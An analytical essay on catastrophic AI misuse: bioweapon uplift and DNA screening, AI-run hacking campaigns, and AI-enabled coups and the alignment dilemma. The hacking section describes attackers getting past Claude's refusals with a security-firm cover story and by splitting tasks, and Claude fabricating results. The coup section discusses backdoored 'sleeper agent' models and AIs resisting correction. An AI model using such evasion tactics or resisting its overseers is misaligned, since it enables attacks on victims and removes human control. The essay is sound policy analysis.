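A person with flawless instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that this keeps the danger from novices very small. Every step of a long plan has to succeed, and she thinks AI helps mainly with research and planning.

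She is right that the odds stay low, but they can still rise several-fold if AI makes a few of the steps much easier. Whether low odds are reassuring depends on how many people try and on whether some of the remaining steps have safeguards. Buying DNA is the best candidate for a step with a safeguard.

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who is ordering and whether the requested sequence resembles part of a known pathogen or toxin. Aum went out of its way to avoid the kind of scrutiny that these checks make routine. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected such checks, together with better-protected models, to remove most of the risk that AI would add.

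For years, DNA companies screened orders voluntarily. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* calls this "largely an honor system", in which a firm that skips the checks may win the customer. Gammack runs a DNA company that already screens, so he would gain from a rule that imposed the same cost on his competitors, but that doesn't make his description wrong.

On 5 November 2026 the US government made DNA screening a condition of federal life-sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Scientists with this funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, and report any orders that raise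 concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years.

The policy applies only to recipients of federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and it probably wouldn't cover a terrorist. Suppliers may find it simplest to screen everybody, but they don't have to, and two bills that could extend the requirement are still before Congress. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose work on open models Nielsen cites, expects the policy to make misuse harder but leave ways around it, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of coverage in the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that screening covers only some routes to a dangerous organism, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

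Other countries may adopt screening partly because they want to sell to Americans. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty, alongside separate efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, restate the 2030 targets published by the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and a hostile buyer should be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. If the buyer could tell, high averages would offer little protection, because the buyer would go to the weakest firm.

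AI may also weaken the screening itself. Most systems check for similarity to known threats, and Gammack warns that they become less reliable as AI produces designs that resemble nothing in nature. The new policy makes the federal agency responsible for testing and updating the methods, if funding is available.

### How much ability becomes uplift?

Before Active Site announced its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is to learn. The forecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

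The news changed their views only a little. For 2028, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered both surveys. Of those, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. These figures include laboratory accidents, so the risk from misuse alone must be lower. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the estimates in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

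The same people expected that if the trial were repeated in 2026, 7% of novices would succeed with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. If half of the novices were to succeed, they would put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 1.3%. So they judged an outbreak unlikely in any one year even if novices became much more capable, though at that rate the chance of at least one over thirty years would be about one in three.

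Forecasts in this field have now been wrong in both directions. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test years later than it did. The people who predicted the trial's results then overestimated how much such models would help a novice. Both errors make sense if test scores and uplift are only loosely connected, at least for beginners.

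Uplift to novices could stay small through years of rising model scores and then grow quickly once the advice is reliably right, because a novice with a wrong answer gains nothing from a model's other abilities. The 2026 models' better advice is a reason to take that possibility seriously and to doubt the forecast of 7%. People who can already do the experiments should benefit sooner, since they can spot a bad suggestion and ask for another, but no published trial has measured how much they benefit.

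## AI-run hacking campaigns: what happened when misuse became real

There is more misuse to study in computer crime than in biology, which has one large trial and very few attacks. Many computer criminals attack constantly, and some now leave most of the work to AI systems. Their record shows what has happened so far when people with bad intentions have had access to capable models.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

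In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not estimate the victims' losses.

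Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If staff time limits how many operations a hacking group can run, people who do only 10 to 20% of the work can run five to ten times as many.

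Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until their sustained activity exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

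Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces defenders would need to check the account or search for the same intruders.

The best evidence for Anthropic's account is the campaign's pace, which reached several operations per second, far faster than a person could direct one by one. This shows that software ran much of the campaign, but not that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. That figure depends on how one counts work, and even if it is right, the AI could have done mostly the easy tasks. Anthropic says the group relied mostly on freely available tools.

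### What attackers have taken since

Other companies and governments reported similar attacks in 2026, so the evidence no longer comes only from Anthropic. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the work itself rose from 13 to 79. Growing interest in the subject may explain part of the increase, because the database counts published reports. The entries range from fake video calls to espionage, and the compilers rate only about half of all entries since 2023 as confirmed.

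Most of the large losses involved stolen data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they accessed systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

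A Russian-speaking espionage operation took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority and email from at least eight organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the operation hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that may have appeared only in the operator's plans or early scouting.

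In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free kit that connects AI models to hacking tools. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, attackers using it took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In a separate campaign they got into more than 2,250 customer accounts at a cloud backup service.

Attacks have also become very cheap. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries a Reuters report on a hacker who gave AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. In a few weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100, at an estimated cost of $5,000, or about $50 per break-in. Some break-ins may have yielded little. The equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja,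 which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support material. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took.

In November, Google reported the first case its researchers had seen of attackers finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that a person built and started, but which then wrote attacks on newly fixed flaws and launched them without anyone's approval.

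The reported financial losses are modest by the standards of large companies. Google found that thieves who broke into corporate AI accounts ran up charges of as much as $1 million. An October attack on OpenCode, a coding platform, affected 1.4% of its users, and some lost up to $1,700 (Forlini, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, 2026). India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, linked AI-assisted attacks to unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). In December Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider that exposed subscriber records. The attackers compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

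These are serious crimes, and stolen messages could endanger Ukrainian officials, who were among the Russian operation's main targets. But these accounts include no reported deaths. The closest to physical harm is a claim by the ShinyHunters affiliates that they could remotely control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes, and there is no report that they did.

### Did AI make the attackers more skilled?

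Anthropic concludes from its cases that people no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes a similar FBI warning that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several complex targets at once. If Anthropic and the FBI are right, AI already helps novices more in hacking than in laboratory biology, where they gained little from it.

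Neither claim has a comparison group, however, and several of the known attackers were not beginners. One group in Anthropic's report found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment that were previously unknown, all in one month. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company. Another of the report's main cases is a state espionage operator. Nobody has said how much the hacker with the very short instructions knew.

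There is better evidence that AI makes attackers faster and lets each of them attack more targets. Using AI this way may require a new skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users are distinguished by how well they coordinate AI systems, not by their technical skill.

### Rising scores in simulated attacks

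Models' measured hacking ability has risen steeply. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested it since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports another large gain in April 2026, by a model Anthropic had just announced. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack that ends with full control of a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

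Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, The Decoder reports. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. But a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of its attempts. Raising the success rate at each step to 98.4% would double that to about 60%.

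Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on shorter, expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025.

OpenAI's ratings of its own models rose just as quickly. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity. In September it judged GPT-6 Astra to be "Critical", the top level. Under OpenAI's 2025 definitions, a "High" model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

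AISI's simulations are easier than real attacks in some important ways. The networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also quotes AISI's caution that testers had explicitly directed the model to attack. The results show what a model can do inside an undefended network, which is only one necessary part of a serious attack.

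### Why the damage has not kept pace

In about a year, models went from failing every expert-level problem to solving most of them. Reported attacks roughly doubled over a similar period, but the worst outcomes were still thefts of data and money. How reassuring this is depends on why the harm didn't become more severe.

One possible explanation is that attackers have not had the best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models through August 2026, only with weaker ones, though it can report only the misuse it detects. In the ARTEX attacks, the FBI found low-cost Chinese models most often. If this is the main explanation, the harm recorded in 2026 came from models much less capable than those AISI tested, and worse harm will probably follow as better models spread.

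Attackers often don't need a better model. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft policy director, said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that they still use "easy, reliable paths" with weaknesses that have existed for years, and that AI speeds them up once they are inside. He thinks state-backed hackers who experiment with AI are still far from matching the best humans. Where a stolen password already works, a model that can discover unknown flaws adds little. The attacker's main difficulty is then finding victims worth robbing and turning stolen data into money, and greater hacking ability solves only part of that.

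Extortionists want victims who can pay, and spies want to stay inside a network unnoticed, so both have reasons not to destroy the networks they break into. The 2026 record contains many attempts at theft and no known attempt at mass killing. It is therefore good evidence that theft often succeeds, but almost no evidence about *s* in the N × a × s model, the chance that an attempt at catastrophe would succeed.

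Even if each of the 177 attacks reported in 2026 had carried some risk of catastrophe, the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk were 1.7% per attack, enough to cause an average of three catastrophes a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 177 attacks.

Finally, some of the damage may be hidden. Google found the fully automated attack system on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The researcher who watched the Chinese-speaking hacker had also been searching for attackers' exposed systems. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and successful espionage may stay secret for years.

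### Restricted models and their open-weight rivals

Developers can try to keep the most dangerous abilities away from attackers. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to a limited group of defensive partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

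Publicly available models rely more on refusals and account bans, which are weaker. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals with a cover story, and criminals can avoid bans by using someone else's account. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran attacks for about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim, and underground shops resell such access.

Refusals also hinder defenders, because a request to analyse an attack can look like a request to carry one out. Forlini reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked a closed model for help, but the model refused. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

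Open-weight models pose a larger problem for restricted release because they follow closely behind closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, a free equivalent would have appeared between August and November. An equivalent of Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. These dates are rough because the gap may change and may be wider for long attacks than for short tasks, but they suggest that restriction delays access by months rather than years.

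Hacking kits are as hard to recall as open-weight models. The developer of ARTEX withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed online.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open-weight models could enable devastating cyberattacks, and has said that governments may need to restrict such models. His company sells closed models that compete with them, which is a reason to treat his advice with caution but doesn't make it wrong. Others argue that open models help defenders more and cite the Hugging Face incident, but one incident can't settle that. Either way, anyone estimating catastrophic risk over decades should assume that attackers will almost certainly gain access to models at most levels of ability, and ask how much defenders will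 have fixed by then.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so greater ability does not by itself change the balance between them. The maker of a program has the advantage of holding the original code and being able to search for flaws before release, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left unrepaired.

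Software fixes can also help attackers. Hindustan Times explains that anyone can compare a program's old and new versions, and the changes tend to point to the flaw. AI makes this comparison much faster. When two flaws in an office printing system became public in August 2026, researchers using AI produced working attacks within a day. Within four days, someone was attacking hundreds of organisations, probably with AI's help.

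The danger depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install one. If the time attackers need to work out the flaw falls from 20 days to one, the company's exposure grows from 10 days to 29. A company that installs the patch within 12 hours avoids this kind of attack in both cases. CERT-In recommends that limit, "where feasible", for known flaws that attackers are already exploiting in internet-facing systems.

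For some machines it isn't feasible. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks that October were older models that no longer received repairs. There is no public evidence that AI played a part in those attacks, but equipment like this would be just as exposed to attackers who use AI.

Defenders can also detect and remove intruders. Google says that current AI kits "trade stealth for velocity", so they leave traces that make them easier to catch. But some ARTEX attacks went from choosing a target to administrator-level control in under three hours, which gives a security team little time to respond. The Russian operator in Anthropic's report had AI agents check its malware against security products and rebuild it whenever a product recognised it. Anthropic fears that such automation could let capable attackers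 get around new defences faster than defenders can deploy them.

It is hard to tell from Google's figures whether attackers or defenders are gaining the advantage. Disclosures of software flaws and attacks using those flaws both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. The rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are finding more of their own flaws, which is good if they then fix them. Attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August alone.

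AI's mistakes hinder both attackers and defenders. Attackers have had to deal with targets that AI made up. After an October repair to PHP, a programming language used for websites, hundreds of supposed attacks appeared online, and defenders had to examine them. They turned out not to work.

### The case for ordinary defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the sceptical position most fully. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and later writing, they accept that people will misuse AI but argue that defences outside the model can contain the harm.

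Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from the start of a fraud, so developers can't remove the harmful use without also removing the ordinary one. They therefore think the main defences should be in email filters, browsers and the systems that criminals want to enter. Those defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for flaws. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful models, because they think such restrictions would be difficult to enforce and would probably leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

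Much of the 2026 record supports them. GTG-1002 succeeded with tasks that each looked harmless in isolation, which is the weakness they describe in safeguards that depend on the model's judgement. Google and CERT-In both found that attackers with AI still relied on familiar weaknesses, including stolen passwords and unpatched software. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these attacks. AI made cybercrime faster and cheaper, but no known AI-assisted attack did more damage than the worst conventional ones.

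Critics reply that attackers may benefit from AI before institutions can adapt, which was also Nielsen's worry. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of technology strengthens this reply. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to change how they work, especially where safety is at stake. That delay would affect a hospital improving its security much more than a criminal, who needs nobody's approval. In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, still did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". By November it was co-publishing a report on attacks that needed no human in the loop.

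Sceptics can answer that not every organisation has to change. A large software company can protect millions of customers overnight with an automatic update, and a cloud provider can repair its own machines without asking anyone. These fixes work well for phones and web services, but poorly for supermarket refrigerators and probably for much of the old industrial equipment in power and water systems, which an attacker would have to disable to kill people on a large scale. Such equipment has some protection because it varies from site to site and operators can often run it by hand. Nobody has yet tested that protection against an attacker who has a model as capable as Astra and wants to destroy rather than steal.

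## Seizure of power by those who control the AI

Restricting access to the most capable models keeps them from most criminals, but the companies that build them and the governments that buy them can still use them. A chief executive or head of government who wanted to misuse such a model would not need to steal a password or lie about their purpose, and filters and account bans would not stop anyone with the authority to remove them.

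*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AXRP podcast. The paper describes a possible future, and no one is known to have attempted such a coup.

### The power to refuse

A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out decrees, and technicians have to keep the telephones and power stations running.

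In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

Soldiers don't always refuse. In June 1989 Chinese troops obeyed orders to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square and killed large numbers of people in Beijing. But a plotter can't be sure in advance who will obey, and anyone he asks may expose him.

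Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, it rises to 59%. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal can lead to others, and an early success for the plotters can persuade more officers to join. AI systems that always obeyed would follow orders regardless of who was winning.

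Generality matters more for seizing power than for misuse by a skilled hacker or biologist. Armed drones can replace some soldiers, but a ruler also depends on supply officers, tax collectors, police and censors. A single system that could do all these jobs would replace many people who could refuse his orders. He could use many narrow systems instead, but he would probably need more people to build and run them, and any of those people could refuse too.

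### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup. In one, a head of state or military commander openly replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Much of this could look like modernisation, and much of it might be genuine modernisation. Even if nobody is planning a coup, an army that buys autonomous vehicles to save money or lives may end up with fewer people who could refuse to take part in one.

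Someone at an AI company could also seize power by secretly training a model to be loyal to him. If the model passed its safety tests and governments and armed forces adopted it, its copies could help him carry out a coup. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But a coup would require much more than reacting to a date, because the model would have to recognise the right moment and carry out a long plan without being detected.

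The remaining route is exclusive access to abilities such as superhuman planning, hacking or weapons design. A few people could use these to gain power until nobody could stop them. Restricted releases, such as those of Mythos Preview and Astra's full hacking abilities, keep dangerous abilities from criminals but add to this risk because fewer people have them. A company's own leaders also always have access before anyone outside it.

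### What else the scenario needs

A coup of this kind requires more than general AI and a person with bad intentions. The AI must be able to replace people in the armed forces and the administration, someone in a position to use it must be willing to act, the checks on that person must fail, and rivals must lack comparable systems.

Current systems don't yet meet the requirement for competence. Even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's trial, and fighting or policing also requires reliable robots. Governments may be slow to adopt AI even after it is good enough. The slow institutional change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a weakness against hackers, but it is reassuring here because soldiers who haven't been replaced can still refuse orders. However, a plotter doesn't have to replace the whole army, only to have enough force to take the capital and discourage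 the rest from intervening.

Wanting to rule is a common ambition, whereas few people want to end the world, as the rarity of groups like Aum Shinrikyo suggests. In the N × a × s model, the number of people with access (N) may therefore be tiny, but each person's yearly chance of making an attempt (a) could be far higher. If 20 people control sufficiently powerful systems and each has a one-in-200 chance of attempting a takeover in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is about 63%. The chance would be the same if a million people had access and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of making an attempt in a given year.

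These numbers are only illustrative. Leaders of established democracies rarely attempt coups. AI could make attempts more common if these leaders hold back because they expect to fail, but it would change little if they hold back on principle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, though nobody has been able to test this.

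Courts, legislatures, elections and the press are the obvious checks on a seizure of power. They are strong in many countries, but a court order has little effect if nobody will enforce it against the ruler. Supporters of a coup can also weaken these checks legally beforehand, by packing a court or changing who commands the police.

Private suppliers provide another check on governments. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Having several suppliers protects a government against one company's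 hidden loyalties. But the dispute, although it was not about a coup, shows that it also lets the government go elsewhere when a company refuses.

No developer seems to have a long lead over its rivals. The AI Security Institute estimates that even leading open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks. A lead that short might be enough to seize power but not to keep it. But the estimate doesn't cover models that companies have not released, and a company's lead could grow if AI speeds up its research. Computing power also matters, because a rival with an equally good model but a hundredth of the chips could run far fewer copies of it.

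Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards that mostly aim to maintain checks on those who control AI and to preserve capable rivals. They want AI companies to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to limit their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

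A legislature, a court and an audit office could have access to the same AI system as the executive without it being released to the public. Enforcement is the harder problem, because an audit would not protect against a president's attempt to seize power if the president could cancel it.

### The alignment tradeoff

So far, the danger has come from AI that does what its operator wants. Developers are trying to build exactly that, partly because an AI with other goals could be dangerous by itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this tension the "AGI alignment dilemma". An AI system is *aligned* with someone when it pursues that person's goals. The dilemma runs roughly as follows:

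1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be capable enough to dominate humanity.
2. If it is misaligned, it will probably have reason to take power, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. If it is aligned with its operators, they can use it to dominate everyone else.
4. So building it risks catastrophe either way.

Both risks depend on the first premise, which assumes AI far more capable than current systems. But the premise gives anyone who fears only one of the risks a reason to take the other seriously. If an AI could overpower humanity for its own ends, an AI under someone's control could presumably do it for that person.

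They defend the second premise against two objections. The first is that moderate power might serve most goals as well as extreme power does, without the AI having to fight humanity. They reply that a vastly superior system would lose little by fighting, and that more resources always help with some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", though not with others, such as "have fun tonight". The second objection is that an AI might act on a collection of habits rather than pursue a single goal. They reply that habits useful in training could include seeking power. They claim only that the premise is credible enough to take seriously, not that they have proved it.

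For the third premise, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw on a 2023 argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich. A completely aligned system serves its operators' aims, good or bad, so operators with a monopoly on such a system could have more power than any current technology provides. This danger might also last longer than the risk of misalignment, which falls if developers learn to align AI reliably. An obedient system remains a risk for as long as it exists, because a trustworthy operator can become corrupt or hand over control to someone worse.

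Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this argument moves too quickly from the definition of alignment to the danger, because the outcome depends on whose goals the system pursues. A system aligned with a president may harm everyone else, but one aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. That answers the conceptual argument, although it's hard to see how to build such a system, since people want incompatible things and someone would have to decide how to weigh them.

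Alignment can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operator's current goals but does not adapt when they change, as a dynamically aligned system does. A usurper would much prefer a dynamically aligned system, because his plans will change as people resist. Static alignment therefore makes some misuse harder, but it is more likely to turn into misalignment as the operator's goals change.

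### Do alignment techniques make misuse easier?

Since the definition doesn't settle the matter, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at how developers align models now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Constitutional AI is similar, except that another model does most of the comparing, based on written principles. Representation engineering changes the patterns of activity inside a model to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power.

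All three give people finer control over what a model does, for good or bad purposes. Methods that make a model more honest can also make it less honest. The Anthropic researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Training a model to be helpful also makes it more useful to people with bad aims. Training it to be harmless works against this, but users often get around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

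Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it. Retraining it requires access that some companies sell, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings. The people who run an AI company have all three kinds of access, so these techniques help them most.

This is a good reason to expect a tradeoff, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung haven't measured one. They reason from how the methods work and call the matter "necessarily speculative". The comparison with no alignment at all is also somewhat artificial, because a model that nobody could direct would have little use of any kind. They leave open the more practical question of whether the next improvement in alignment prevents more harm than it enables.

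Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that the answer may be no for *language agents*, which store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) had proposed using them in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Older methods can go wrong because a designer has to express a goal as a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red brick's underside. The AI turned the red brick upside down instead. A language agent can take the instruction in words, and people can read its plans.

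Yum points out that terrorists and rogue states can also write instructions for language agents. If these agents make AI easier to align with people's intentions, that includes harmful intentions. The number of harmful systems will then grow, and Yum thinks the damage will probably exceed the benefits. Even a mistaken belief that alignment had become easy could encourage people to try to build such systems. Unlike Friederich, Yum is mainly concerned with people who don't yet control a powerful system.

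The weak step in the argument is the inference that more misuse will lead to more harm than good. Yum argues that some harms are irreversible, that malicious users can skip the testing that delays beneficial products, and that causing harm is easier than sustaining benefits. But a catastrophe from misalignment could also be irreversible, and easier alignment might prevent it. Yum replies that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing an AI that tried to write Christmas carols and produced nonsense. That program was weak, so its failure is poor evidence of how a system strong enough to threaten humanity would fail.

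In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini is sceptical of the broader conclusion that progress on alignment probably makes AI more dangerous overall. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't draw that conclusion either. They say alignment techniques could be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse, depending on how much they increase it and how much they reduce misalignment.

### Systems that refuse their own makers

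A system that obeyed most orders but refused to help anyone, including its developer, seize power would avoid the simple form of the dilemma. One early attempt is Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to soldiers and officials refusing to take part in a coup.

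Such a rule could restore some of the check that is lost when AI replaces people, provided the model follows it. But those who control the model can retrain it to remove the rule. A plotter would need engineers to do this, and they might refuse or report him. Still, perhaps only a handful of technicians would have the power to refuse, where thousands of soldiers and officials had it before. If AI did the retraining as well, even that check might disappear.

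To stop the people who control it from seizing power, an AI system would have to resist being changed. That conflicts with a common aim in safety research, *corrigibility*, which means that people can correct a system after they have built it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that a superintelligent AI would have to resist correction on the subject of democracy to protect it, and that a small group would still control its original training. Laws could require developers to open that training to auditors, although it isn't clear who would pass or enforce them.

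A permanent rule is also dangerous if it is wrong. A rule never to help overthrow the government would protect a dictator from a democratic uprising, and a rule to follow the law would not stop a ruler who had rewritten the law. If the system's concept of legitimate power were wrong, nobody could correct it. Some have suggested going further and building AI that no operator controls, much as a constitutional court is independent of the government. But people might know that such a system was independent without knowing how far its goals differed from theirs.

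A better compromise may be to keep the system correctable but require several independent bodies to approve any change to its most important rules. This is less secure than a rule nobody can change, since the bodies could collude or a leader could gain control of them. But it would leave a way to fix mistakes, and a plotter would again need many people to cooperate.

The system's agency also affects the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI with stable goals of its own, including a goal of resisting misuse, could be very hard to misuse. An AGI with little agency would not deliberately resist, so it would be less dangerous by itself but easier to misuse. In current systems, agency may instead increase the risk of misuse, because agents can take harmful actions and give attackers more ways to manipulate them.

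The dilemma is therefore avoidable. A system can refuse some orders no matter who gives them, and measures outside the system can reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and less intense competition between companies and states. They also recommend testing for misuse by a model's designers as well as its users. But a tradeoff remains if an AI's owner can redirect it at will, since the owner may attempt a coup.

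### How bad would it be?

Disempowering people on a very large scale can be a catastrophe even if few people die. A lasting dictatorship over a large country would therefore qualify, but a coup that collapsed within hours, as Yoon's attempt did, would not.

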